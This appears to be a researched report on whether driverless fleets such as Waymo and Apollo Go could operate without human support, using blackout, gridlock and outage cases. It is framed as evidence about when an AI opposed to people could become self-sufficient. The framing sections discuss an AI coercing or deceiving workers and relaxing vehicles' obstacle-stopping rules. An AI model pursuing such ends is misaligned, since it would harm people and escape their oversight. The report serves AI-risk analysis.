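# Could Driverless Fleets Keep Running Without Human-Run Support Systems?

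## The question, and how a driverless fleet works

A driverless fleet is a group of taxis or trucks that carry people or goods on public roads with nobody on board to drive or take over. The largest in the United States belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), it had 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. The cars drive themselves, but people do nearly all the supporting work: they mend the roads and signals, run the mobile networks and the power grid, plug the cars in, change the tyres, and occasionally answer a request for help when a car's software can't work out what to do.

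Research on AI risk raises the question of whether a driverless fleet could keep running if the people who support it stopped working. Some researchers take seriously the possibility that an AI system might pursue goals people oppose and so lose their cooperation, because they would refuse to work for it, be unable to, or no longer be there. Such an AI would still run on machines that need chips, fuel and spare parts from elsewhere. Today's driverless vehicles seem to be evidence that the AI could fetch these supplies, but that evidence is weaker the more the vehicles depend on human work.

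In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed the milestone behind this question. She offered it in January 2026 as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence". A self-sufficient AI population consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The test is whether the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died.

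An AI that could run a power station in principle doesn't meet this definition if people still run the power stations and nobody has built the robots to replace them. Cotra thinks today's systems clearly lack the required abilities, but that a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. This matters for risk because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. Her examples include quartz mines, wafer plants and data centres, and something has to carry the material between them.

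### One trip, from dispatch to depot

Before offering rides in a new area, Waymo maps it in detail, down to lane markers, kerbs and stop signs. The car compares this stored model of the road, called an HD map, with what it senses. Waymo (2020) described testing and verifying each map before sharing it with the fleet. The onboard system can recognise a road closure or building site missing from the map and adjust, so a slightly outdated map does not by itself stop a car.

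When a rider asks for a car, the company's dispatch system assigns one, and the car plans its route from the map before setting off. Waymo tells its riders that the car may change its route on the way if it meets something hard to get through. Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) describes four teams of people who supported the service: technicians, dispatchers, a response team and rider support. The technicians regularly checked the sensors, much as a crew checks a plane before a flight.

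On the road, the automated driving system takes over. This onboard hardware and software perceives the road, plans and drives. It locates the car by matching live sensor data to the stored map, so it does not rely on satellite positioning alone. Regulators call its job the dynamic driving task. In *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, this task covers steering, braking, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and responding to events, all in real time. It excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations, so a vehicle can do all of its own driving in the regulator's sense even if somebody else handles all of the logistics.

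The system does this job only within its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it to work in. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes one such domain. It covers all road types, speed limits and hours, as well as rain and fog, within a mapped area of the state. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway. Waymo can narrow these limits for some or all of its cars at any time.

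Detours are a further problem for trucks. A diversion off the freeway may take a heavy truck outside its operational design domain, and the truck may then have to stop, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). This now matters in practice because California has adopted new rules that open the state to heavy driverless trucks, as the department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

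Driverless vehicles sometimes request human help when their software is uncertain how to proceed. In what the industry calls remote assistance, people at a distance respond to these requests or suggest a path, usually without steering the vehicle. Much of what the public knows about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only advise, and that the truck acts on the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. Motional, a robotaxi company, gave the example of a car that stops at odd traffic controls in a pick-up area and sends a proposed plan to an agent, who approves it or suggests an alternative, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. Tesla gives its staff the most control, allowing them to drive the vehicle directly as a last resort, starting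 at 2 mph or less and never going above 10 mph.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment for its 3,000 cars. That comes to about 1.8 minutes of staffed time per ride, averaged over a week, and the assistants must spend some of that time waiting for requests. The average ride therefore takes very little human attention, but a few rides cannot finish without help, while many may need none.

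A vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system, and departure from the operational design domain as typical causes. Losing contact with the remote assistants can also lead to a minimal risk condition. Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional wrote that its cars come to a controlled stop.

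Aurora writes in its letter that its trucks operate safely without remote assistants. "Safely" here includes pulling off the freeway and waiting, which is good for other road users but leaves the cargo stuck until the problem clears or somebody comes. Motional may send field staff to a car that its remote agents cannot free. Several things a fleet needs can also fail at once. Waymo (2026) told the utilities commission that during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, its cars waited at dark traffic signals for remote confirmation while the company's own facilities lost power.

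When its battery runs low, our taxi goes back to the depot. Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off* described a San Francisco depot a few years ago where a car would drive itself to an open charger and show a "low battery" icon on its dome, and a technician would plug it in. Cars were also cleaned and repaired there. About 70 workers staff each depot, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which put the fleet at over 3,800 vehicles. Waymo had about as many remote assistants on duty worldwide, though the depot number may count every shift. Waymo says the remote assistants are a small part of the staff behind the fleet, which also includes mechanics, cleaners, guards, and the electricians who build and maintain the chargers.

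### How long each kind of support might last

A support system is any service outside the vehicle that a fleet needs and that people run. Its time to failure is how long the fleet keeps working after that one service stops. From the way the parts work, one can guess at an order:

| Time to failure | What people stop providing | What happens to the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Remote answers | A vehicle that needs an answer waits or pulls over; the others drive on |
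| Hours to days | Charging and fuel | Batteries and tanks run down |
| Months | Map updates, tyres | The stored map drifts away from the real road; worn tyres make vehicles unsafe |
| Years | Pavement repair, replacement vehicles | Roads break up, and the fleet shrinks through wear and crashes |

These are rough, untested order-of-magnitude estimates, and the evidence could move any of them up or down a row. They also describe different kinds of failure. Empty batteries stop all the vehicles at about the same time, while unanswered requests for remote help stop them one at a time.

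In a simple model, each vehicle randomly meets a situation that only a person can clear, on average once every *H* hours of driving, and nobody comes to rescue it. The share of the fleet still moving after *t* hours of driving is *e*^(−*t*/*H*). If *H* is 100 hours, about 37% of the vehicles are still moving after 100 hours, and under 1% after 500. If *H* is 10,000 hours, batteries limit the fleet far more than the lack of human help does.

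Outsiders don't know *H*. Waymo and May Mobility, a company that runs driverless shuttles, both declined to tell Senator Markey how often remote sessions occur, calling the information confidential. Even that number would overstate the need for people, because Waymo says its driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. But the model could understate the need, because it ignores the problems a stuck vehicle causes for those behind it.

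If a technician has to plug in the vehicles, a fleet can run out of charge even while the chargers and the grid are working. Its time to failure then depends on when technicians stop plugging vehicles in, rather than on when the power fails.

### Four ways to lose people's cooperation

In Cotra's thought experiment, people are gone. Every support system eventually stops, some sooner than others, and nobody repairs anything. But some things immediately get easier for a driverless truck, because the other traffic disappears and no one competes for the fuel and spare parts left in tanks and warehouses.

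People might instead refuse to work for the AI while the infrastructure stands. They would presumably want electricity and passable roads for themselves, and if they maintained these, a fleet could keep using them until someone shut it out. Its problem would be the services that exist only for the fleet, such as depots, remote assistance and map updates.

Some people might also go on working because the AI pays them, coerces them, or keeps them unaware of whom they are working for. Cotra thinks AIs might manipulate or force some people into supplying infrastructure, and might even control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. The number of people needed then matters most. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people altogether, but both think the need for them will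 shrink in stages. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She argues that once thousands or hundreds would be enough, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious concern. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person still there to repair the robot or unload the self-driving truck. For a fleet, the question is how many such workers it needs, with which skills, and in how many places at once.

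Finally, people might obstruct the fleet by blocking roads, cutting power or damaging vehicles. Today's driverless vehicles are easy to stop on purpose because their makers design them to stop for obstacles. Motional's cars, for example, will not proceed when an object is in their planned path, even if a remote agent suggests it. An AI that controlled the software could perhaps relax that rule, but the vehicles would still have to get past any barricade.

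### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can make the case against treating driverless fleets as evidence in three premises:

1. Driverless fleets depend on support systems that people run.
2. Those systems stop when the people withdraw.
3. Neither the fleet, nor an AI running it, could replace them in time.

It follows, the sceptic concludes, that today's driverless operations tell us little about logistics without people.

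The conclusion is about evidence, and it leaves open whether a future AI with machines nobody has built yet could move all the goods it wanted. "In time" means before the fleet fails, so the difficulty of replacing a service has to be compared with how soon losing it would stop the fleet. An AI would have days to find a way to plug in vehicles, but years to learn how to resurface a highway. The argument also depends on how cooperation is lost. If some people keep working, only the systems whose workers have left will stop. If people refuse to help the AI but maintain the grid for themselves, the grid may not stop at all.

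There seems to be no public record of a fleet left to run without people, so the evidence is indirect. Power cuts and network failures have hit real fleets, but usually only one service fails, and people hurry to restore it. Companies' technical records and safety filings describe what vehicles need from servers and maps. Researchers have tested machine perception on worn and blocked roads, one fault at a time under controlled conditions. Supply calculations, breakdown and wear records, and past shortages give actual figures for how long energy and parts last, though many of these come from ordinary vehicles with drivers.

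Driverless trucking is the closest match for the cargo an AI would need to move, and its operating records include the work at each end of the highway. Armies have tried autonomous supply vehicles where an enemy wants to stop them, with soldiers there to load and repair them. Strikes and mass absences are the closest match for people refusing to work, since many workers stop at once and the equipment stays in place. None of these events has removed everyone, so the evidence about running a fleet with no people has to come from partial failures and from arguments about what engineers could build.

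## Case reports: power cuts, dark signals and lost mobile coverage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and by evening Waymo's robotaxis were stopped at intersections, some in the way of buses and emergency crews. The outage is probably the most fully documented public case of a driverless fleet losing a support system, because the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo and the city to explain in writing what had happened.

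Most of the numbers come from Waymo, which was slow to release them. At a conference before the commission on 9 January 2026, its representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily released some of the figures, which showed that 829 of its cars had operated in the area without power at some point between noon and 11 pm. That was probably most of its San Francisco fleet, which *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) put at 800 to 1,000 cars. In February the city's transport agency and its fire, police and emergency management departments responded jointly in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

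### Saturday afternoon, hour by hour

In the timeline below, the entries about the fleet come from Waymo and those about the city's services from SFMTA.

| Time | Waymo's fleet | The city's services |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark. Cars cross them without notable trouble. | |
| 2:20 pm | | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
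| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. | Dispatchers begin phoning Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for remote confirmation rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down. | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
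| 5:32 pm | | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car fully blocks the avenue, and a dispatcher is still on hold with the company at 5:53 pm. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park its cars or bring them in. | |
| 6 to 8 pm | | Reports of stuck cars reach their peak. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out. | |

The two accounts don't quite agree about the early afternoon. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable issues with dark signals in the first hours. But the fire crew had already moved one of them by hand, and at around 2:30 pm someone called the city's 311 complaint line about a robotaxi stuck at a dark light at Divisadero and Geary, as Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell reported. Both accounts could be true, since a few stuck cars among hundreds may look normal from the company's control room.

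Suspending the service did not clear the streets. According to Mission Local (2025), the cars still had to cross the same dark intersections to reach a parking space or a depot, and the public did not hear of the suspension until shortly after 7 pm. Tow truck operators told reporters they spent hours hauling Waymo cars away, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately.

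City records contain 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA merged repeat calls about the same car and left out complaints that gave no location. Reports about driverless cars rose sevenfold while 911 calls rose by only about 40%, so people's tendency to call the authorities more during a blackout could explain only part of the increase. In seven of the incidents, a stopped Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, one of them for 41 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many more incidents because staff prioritized responding to the emergency over keeping records.

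Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between roughly 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed during an emergency activation in June 2025, when there was no blackout. Dispatchers called five times, for 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required driverless operators to staff a line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

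### How much help the cars needed

Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area that day, which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars by hand.

These are counts of stops. KQED and the county transportation authority's hearing summary, SFCTA (2026), both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so the average car stopped nearly twice. A two-minute pause counts the same as an hour spent blocking a street. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, and at a March hearing its staff declined to tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

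The measure can overstate the need for help because Waymo's total includes cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers, or a stationary vehicle in front. The company also pointed out that, without an expert reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain whether a car needed the help it received or would have moved off anyway.

It can also understate the need for human help. If a car asked for confirmation and got its answer after 90 seconds, the stop doesn't appear in the count, even though a person may have resolved it. And a car that "drove on" in the 96% may have done so only because a remote assistant told it the intersection was safe. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's public account of the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four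 crossings. That is strong evidence that the cars could handle dark signals most of the time, but Waymo has not said how many of the crossings followed a human answer.

The number of manual retrievals is more certain, though not exact. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62, SFCTA counted at least 63, and SFMTA calculated an upper limit of 64 from the percentage. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves, while the city had documented at least four. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of traffic, so a retrieval doesn't prove that the car couldn't have driven home.

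These figures give rough limits on *H*, the average hours of driving before a vehicle needs a person to clear its way. The 829 cars can have spent at most 829 × 11 = 9,119 hours in the area, and probably spent far fewer. That is at most 5.7 hours per stoppage event and 147 hours per retrieval. If every stoppage had needed a person, fewer than 2% of the cars would still be moving after 24 hours of driving without human help. If only the retrievals had needed one, up to about 85% would still be moving. The published record doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and both figures describe a blackout rather than a normal day.

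Waymo could narrow this range by publishing how many requests its cars made, how many a person answered, and what the cars did when no answer came. But according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies that answered the senator's letters refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

### Why the requests piled up

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then go in order of arrival. In some cases, the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and normally waits only a short time for the answer. On 20 December, hundreds of cars kept coming to dark signals, and requests came in faster than remote assistants could answer them, so the cars sat at the intersections waiting.

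In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Nobody outside the company knows how many were working on the night of the blackout. About half of the workforce is overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, and one San Francisco supervisor was incredulous that the city should depend on people in the Philippines in an emergency. Distance was probably not the problem, because a signal takes only about a quarter of a second to reach the overseas staff, while the cars wait for minutes.

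Suppose, to use invented rates, that each of 70 agents needs 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, the staff more or less keep up. At 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting. A car joining the queue then would wait over four minutes. A modest rise in demand can therefore overwhelm a service that had been working, which would fit Waymo's account of a fairly smooth afternoon followed by sudden trouble at 5 pm.

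This arithmetic exaggerates the backlog in one respect, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If 829 moving cars send 200 requests a minute, each car asks for help about once every four minutes. Once about 250 cars are standing still, the other 580 send only 140 requests a minute, and the queue stops growing. From then on, the fleet can move only as fast as people answer. If the agents all walked out, half of these imaginary cars would be stationary within three minutes and nearly all of them within twenty.

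The real rates were presumably much lower, since 1,593 long stops over eleven hours is about 2.4 a minute. But that count excludes requests that were answered quickly, and the agents also had to cover Waymo's other cities.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue of requests can cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone. He noticed in images from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive might then spend time on a car that can't move while the one at the front of the jam waits. Smith thinks the underlying problem could be treating each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo reported that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems.

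### Waymo's fix

Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. If that is right, the cars were able to cross most of these intersections without human confirmation and waited because a company rule required it.

By the end of January Waymo had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as being in a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the supervisors that when cars in such a region meet dark lights, "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

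The fix reduces the number of requests entering the queue instead of adding staff. If the hypothetical 200 requests a minute fell below 140, the same 70 people would clear the backlog. Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its programme manager for incident response couldn't say how many people it had added.

A person or system still has to notice the outage and tell the fleet, and the message has to reach the cars. An AI running the fleet would find this easy if it had a working data link. The change also addresses only one kind of question, since knowing that the power is out doesn't help a car determine whether it can pass a fallen cable or a police officer directing traffic.

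There seems to be no public record of a later blackout of similar size that tested the fix. The December outage was the first of several around the holidays, and some customers had no power for up to three days, according to KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis*. SFMTA mentions press reports of stopped cars on those later days too, but Waymo was still sending out the update around then, so these incidents don't show how well the finished version works. The fleet's well-known failures in San Francisco since then, in July and November 2026, had other causes.

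### Did the cars lose their signal?

In the first days, many people suspected the mobile network. Axios reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and experts guessed that the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. A Waymo spokesperson seemed to agree, telling Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the scale of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations.

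Waymo later blamed a concentrated spike in requests, both in its public post on the outage and in its January filing to the commission. Neither document mentions mobile coverage. Waymo has not withdrawn its earlier statement, and no public network records show which streets lost service and when.

A complete loss of contact doesn't fit well with the rest of the evidence. Waymo probably couldn't have received a surge of requests if the cars had been unable to send them, and it also directed the fleet to pull over and park. Weak or patchy coverage in some streets remains plausible. A poor connection carries short messages better than images and video, so a car might have sent its request and still waited a long time for an assistant to see the scene. Both problems may also have occurred at once in different parts of the city.

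The two problems need different remedies. More staff would shorten a queue but wouldn't help a car that has no signal. In either case, a car could carry on if it had received notice of the blackout before the connection failed.

Matthew Wansley, a Cardozo law professor who studies automotive technology, told the New York Times that driverless technology should cope with communication dropouts and is "not supposed to rely on an immediate communications link", according to HITS 96.5's *Massive San Francisco power outage stalls Waymo robotaxis across city*. But he thought remote help might be more critical to safe operation than outsiders know. Companies often design their vehicles to pull over when they lose contact, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that this assumes the vehicle can find its way to the roadside without help.

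### Stopped in a live lane

Smith asks whether a car that halts in an active traffic lane and waits for advice has reached a minimal risk condition, the stable stop expected of a car that can't continue. The answer affects the car's level under SAE J3016, the standard scale that engineers and regulators use. A level 4 system handles its own failures, including reaching a minimal risk condition, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over on request.

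Smith reasons that level 4 is the right label if the car either keeps moving safely while it waits for an answer or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it would "pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver wouldn't, level 3 is arguably the better label. For four years he has argued that the standard needs minimum requirements for a stopped state to count as a minimal risk condition. Without them, almost any standstill could qualify, including one that traps an ambulance.

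There is a case for stopping, because a stationary robotaxi is unlikely to run anybody over and a wrong guess at a busy, dark intersection could kill someone. Spencer Penn, a former Waymo product manager, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the vehicles had, if anything, taken the safe option and pulled over. But the two reporters pointed out that many of them had stopped in the middle of traffic. Waiting for confirmation may also be meant only as a pause within the trip, not as a minimal risk condition. This hardly answers Smith, because a car that pauses in a lane until a person replies relies on that person to get it moving again.

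When a driverless cargo truck fails, the fleet loses only that truck if it pulls clear of the road, but a truck that stops in the only open lane also blocks everything behind it. The head of San Francisco's firefighters' union said from experience in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that when the first car in a long line doesn't know what to do, the others "turn into paperweights". Suppose 20 trucks travel in line and each has a 1% chance of stopping in the lane. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The earlier model of a fleet failing one vehicle at a time is therefore too optimistic for roads with only one open lane.

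### Crowds and flat batteries

On 4 July 2026, part of the fleet got stuck again, this time without a citywide blackout. More than 100,000 people came to the north of San Francisco for fireworks on the Golden Gate Bridge, and the roads around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, became gridlocked. Over 30 Waymo cars blocked the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a long line of them also blocking Edie Road, a key connecting road. Many cars drove away once the congestion eased. Others ran out of charge while idling and had to be towed, but Waymo declined to say how many.

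The robotaxis were only part of the problem. Uber, which competes with Waymo and had an interest in blaming it, reported that two thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were driving at 10 mph or less at 9 pm. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors called the stalled robotaxis one ingredient in a "stew of bad things". One passenger told KQED that her bus had moved less than a block in 45 minutes, and that drivers had to be "sneaky" to get anywhere. This may partly explain why the robotaxis fared badly, since people in a jam squeeze through gaps and bend rules in ways a cautious driving system won't. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state that the robotaxis had struggled with the growing crowds even before the fireworks started.

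It is unclear here too whether the cars lost mobile coverage. Many people in the area said they had lost phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, told the station that a car without communications is stuck because it can't get help. He added that if a hundred cars get stuck at once, a few dozen assistants can't free them all at the same time. But phones failing in a crowd doesn't prove that the cars lost their connection, and Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

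The flat batteries are more informative because one failure led to another. The grid was working, but the jam held the cars in place while their computers and sensors presumably kept drawing power, and some of the cars' batteries ran down. After that, no answer from remote staff could have moved those cars. They needed tow trucks, which had to get through the same streets.

In August 2023 about ten cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. Cruise said crowds at a music festival across the city had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars. Like Waymo's 2025 remark about connectivity, this explanation came without records that outsiders could check. Public data on such incidents was limited from the start. When the state allowed Waymo to begin commercial driverless service, SFMTA, SFCTA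 and the San Francisco Planning Department objected that the permit did not require the company to report when its cars interfered with traffic.

The autumn storms of 2026 flooded streets, a problem that no message about a power cut would have solved. On 18 November Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars couldn't get through the flooding and caused jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, before the next storms arrived, it stopped all service in the city indefinitely (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This was sensible for the city, and the mayor thanked the company, but it also means there is no evidence of how the cars would have coped in those storms.

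### Reading short, local outages

Every one of these cases ended with people stepping in. On 20 December, remote assistants worked through the queue, police directed traffic at intersections, tow trucks collected cars, and PG&E's crews restored power. Waymo took its cars out of service about six hours after the first signals failed. A large outage can therefore overwhelm remote assistance within an afternoon, even with staff working, but nobody has observed what a fleet does on the second day of a blackout if no one collects the cars. Unlike a failure in Wuhan, none of these events stopped a whole fleet at once.

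Complaints and news reports also make the cars look worse than they are, because nobody has a reason to call 311 about a robotaxi that crosses a dark intersection without trouble. Rescues make the cars look better than they are in company figures, because when a tow truck removes one stuck car, the ten behind it drive on and are counted as needing no retrieval.

How well the blackout predicts the effects of losing human cooperation depends on who has left. If Waymo's staff refused to work while the rest of the city carried on, the cars in another blackout would face the same crowded, dark intersections with nobody answering their requests for help. If everyone were gone, a dark signal would be harmless, because there would be no cross traffic to give way to and no ambulance to block. A car under the old rule would still wait there for an answer. Waymo changed that rule with a software update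 in under six weeks, and an AI in control of the fleet could presumably do the same. The cars with flat batteries in the Presidio would still have needed a tow truck and a person or machine to hitch them up.

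## Cloud services, maps and retraining: technical records and a fleet-wide failure

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, the driverless service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of main roads and elevated expressways in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The fault was apparently in the operator's own systems, unlike the trouble in San Francisco three months earlier, which began with a fire at a substation.

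Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some robotaxis stopped in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing. Other drivers rear-ended a few of them, but police reported no injuries. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into moving traffic, and a few stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

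### What is known about the cause

Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. They did not say in their statement how many cars had stopped. The widely repeated figure of at least 100 came from a traffic officer in a video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

In July the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) reported in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that 80 to 100 cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk routine that stopped them where they were. The article names no source for this. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had already made a similar guess. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that when many cars stop at once, a broken link to the backend is a likelier cause than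 the driving software.

Passengers received two explanations. One man, Lu Guanggu, got an automated message after about half an hour citing a "network issue". Another passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, but the agent who answered the emergency line then told him it was the network, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). "Network" could mean the mobile network, Baidu's servers, or a login service that had started rejecting the cars, and these would look the same to a passenger.

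By early September, Baidu had not published the cause of the failure or its fixes, as FintecDaily noted. The findings that Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April don't seem to have appeared either. In August, Baidu revised its terms of service, which now list network failure, lost communications, hacking and power failure as known risks that riders accept.

The most useful technical clue is Lu's report that his car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. If he remembers correctly, the car could still drive and had been waiting for input from outside. But this is one passenger's account, and he couldn't have seen whether the car moved by itself or somebody steered it remotely.

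The share of the fleet that failed is also unclear. Baidu had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan, according to Tech Brew, so 100 stopped cars would be about a tenth of them. Nobody has published how many were on the road at 9 pm, or how many stopped at the kerb, where no one had reason to call the police. The fault may have hit every car, or only those that used one group of servers or one version of the software. The second possibility would mean that some cars could keep running while others lost their cloud services.

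Either way, many cars stopped together, whereas the earlier model assumed that vehicles fail one at a time. A shared server adds a second way for the fleet to fail, and the harm depends heavily on whether anyone can repair it. Suppose serious cloud failures happen at random, on average once every six months, and engineers take five hours to fix each one. The fleet is then available about 99.9% of the time. If nobody can fix them, the first failure stops the fleet permanently, and half of all such fleets would have stopped within about four months.

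### Four months off the road, and a new standard

Apollo Go's customer service first told Wang that operations had resumed, then confirmed on 1 April that it had suspended the whole Wuhan service. Bloomberg reported in *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) that the government had stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, which barred Baidu and its competitors from expanding their fleets or starting new trials. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxi authorisations were in force again by 23 July.

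Most of Baidu's Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks that month. On 3 August riders could book them again in three districts, according to Phoenix Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Users in the Economic Development Zone completed trips, while in Caidian the app took orders but no car came for a long time. It took an evening to clear the roads and four months to get permission to use them again. The four-month delay is evidence about regulators and public trust, but says little about how hard the fault was to repair.

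Meanwhile China finished its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, which had been in development since 2025, well before the stoppage. The industry ministry completed the draft for approval in June 2026 and took comments from 17 to 24 June, according to 新华社 (Xinhua), in *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026). The authorities issued the standard on 30 July as GB 44721-2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 for both passenger and freight vehicles. Models that already have approval have until 1 August 2028 to comply, according to News18a's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving*.

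The June draft, as Phoenix Tech paraphrased it, required a driving system to work out a reasonable response with its own onboard resources if communications became unstable or remote assistance failed. Global China EV's *LiDAR mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* described the requirement more narrowly, saying that a level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance to perform the dynamic driving task. An earlier version still allowed remote help with collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests, and set requirements for monitoring communications, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). The final text also covers remote assistance, as TechNode reported in September. But the ministry's summary, carried by 央视新闻 (CCTV News) in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), doesn't mention lost communications,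 so public descriptions of the rule on lost communications are mostly based on drafts.

Sun Hang, one of the drafters, was clearer about how a car should stop, telling the Xinhua reporter 唐 (Tang, 2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* that a level 4 vehicle should move itself to a safe area where it doesn't block traffic. Bryant Walker Smith had asked for something similar when he argued that not every standstill should count as a minimal risk condition. Cars that stopped in the fast lane of an elevated road would presumably not meet Sun's description.

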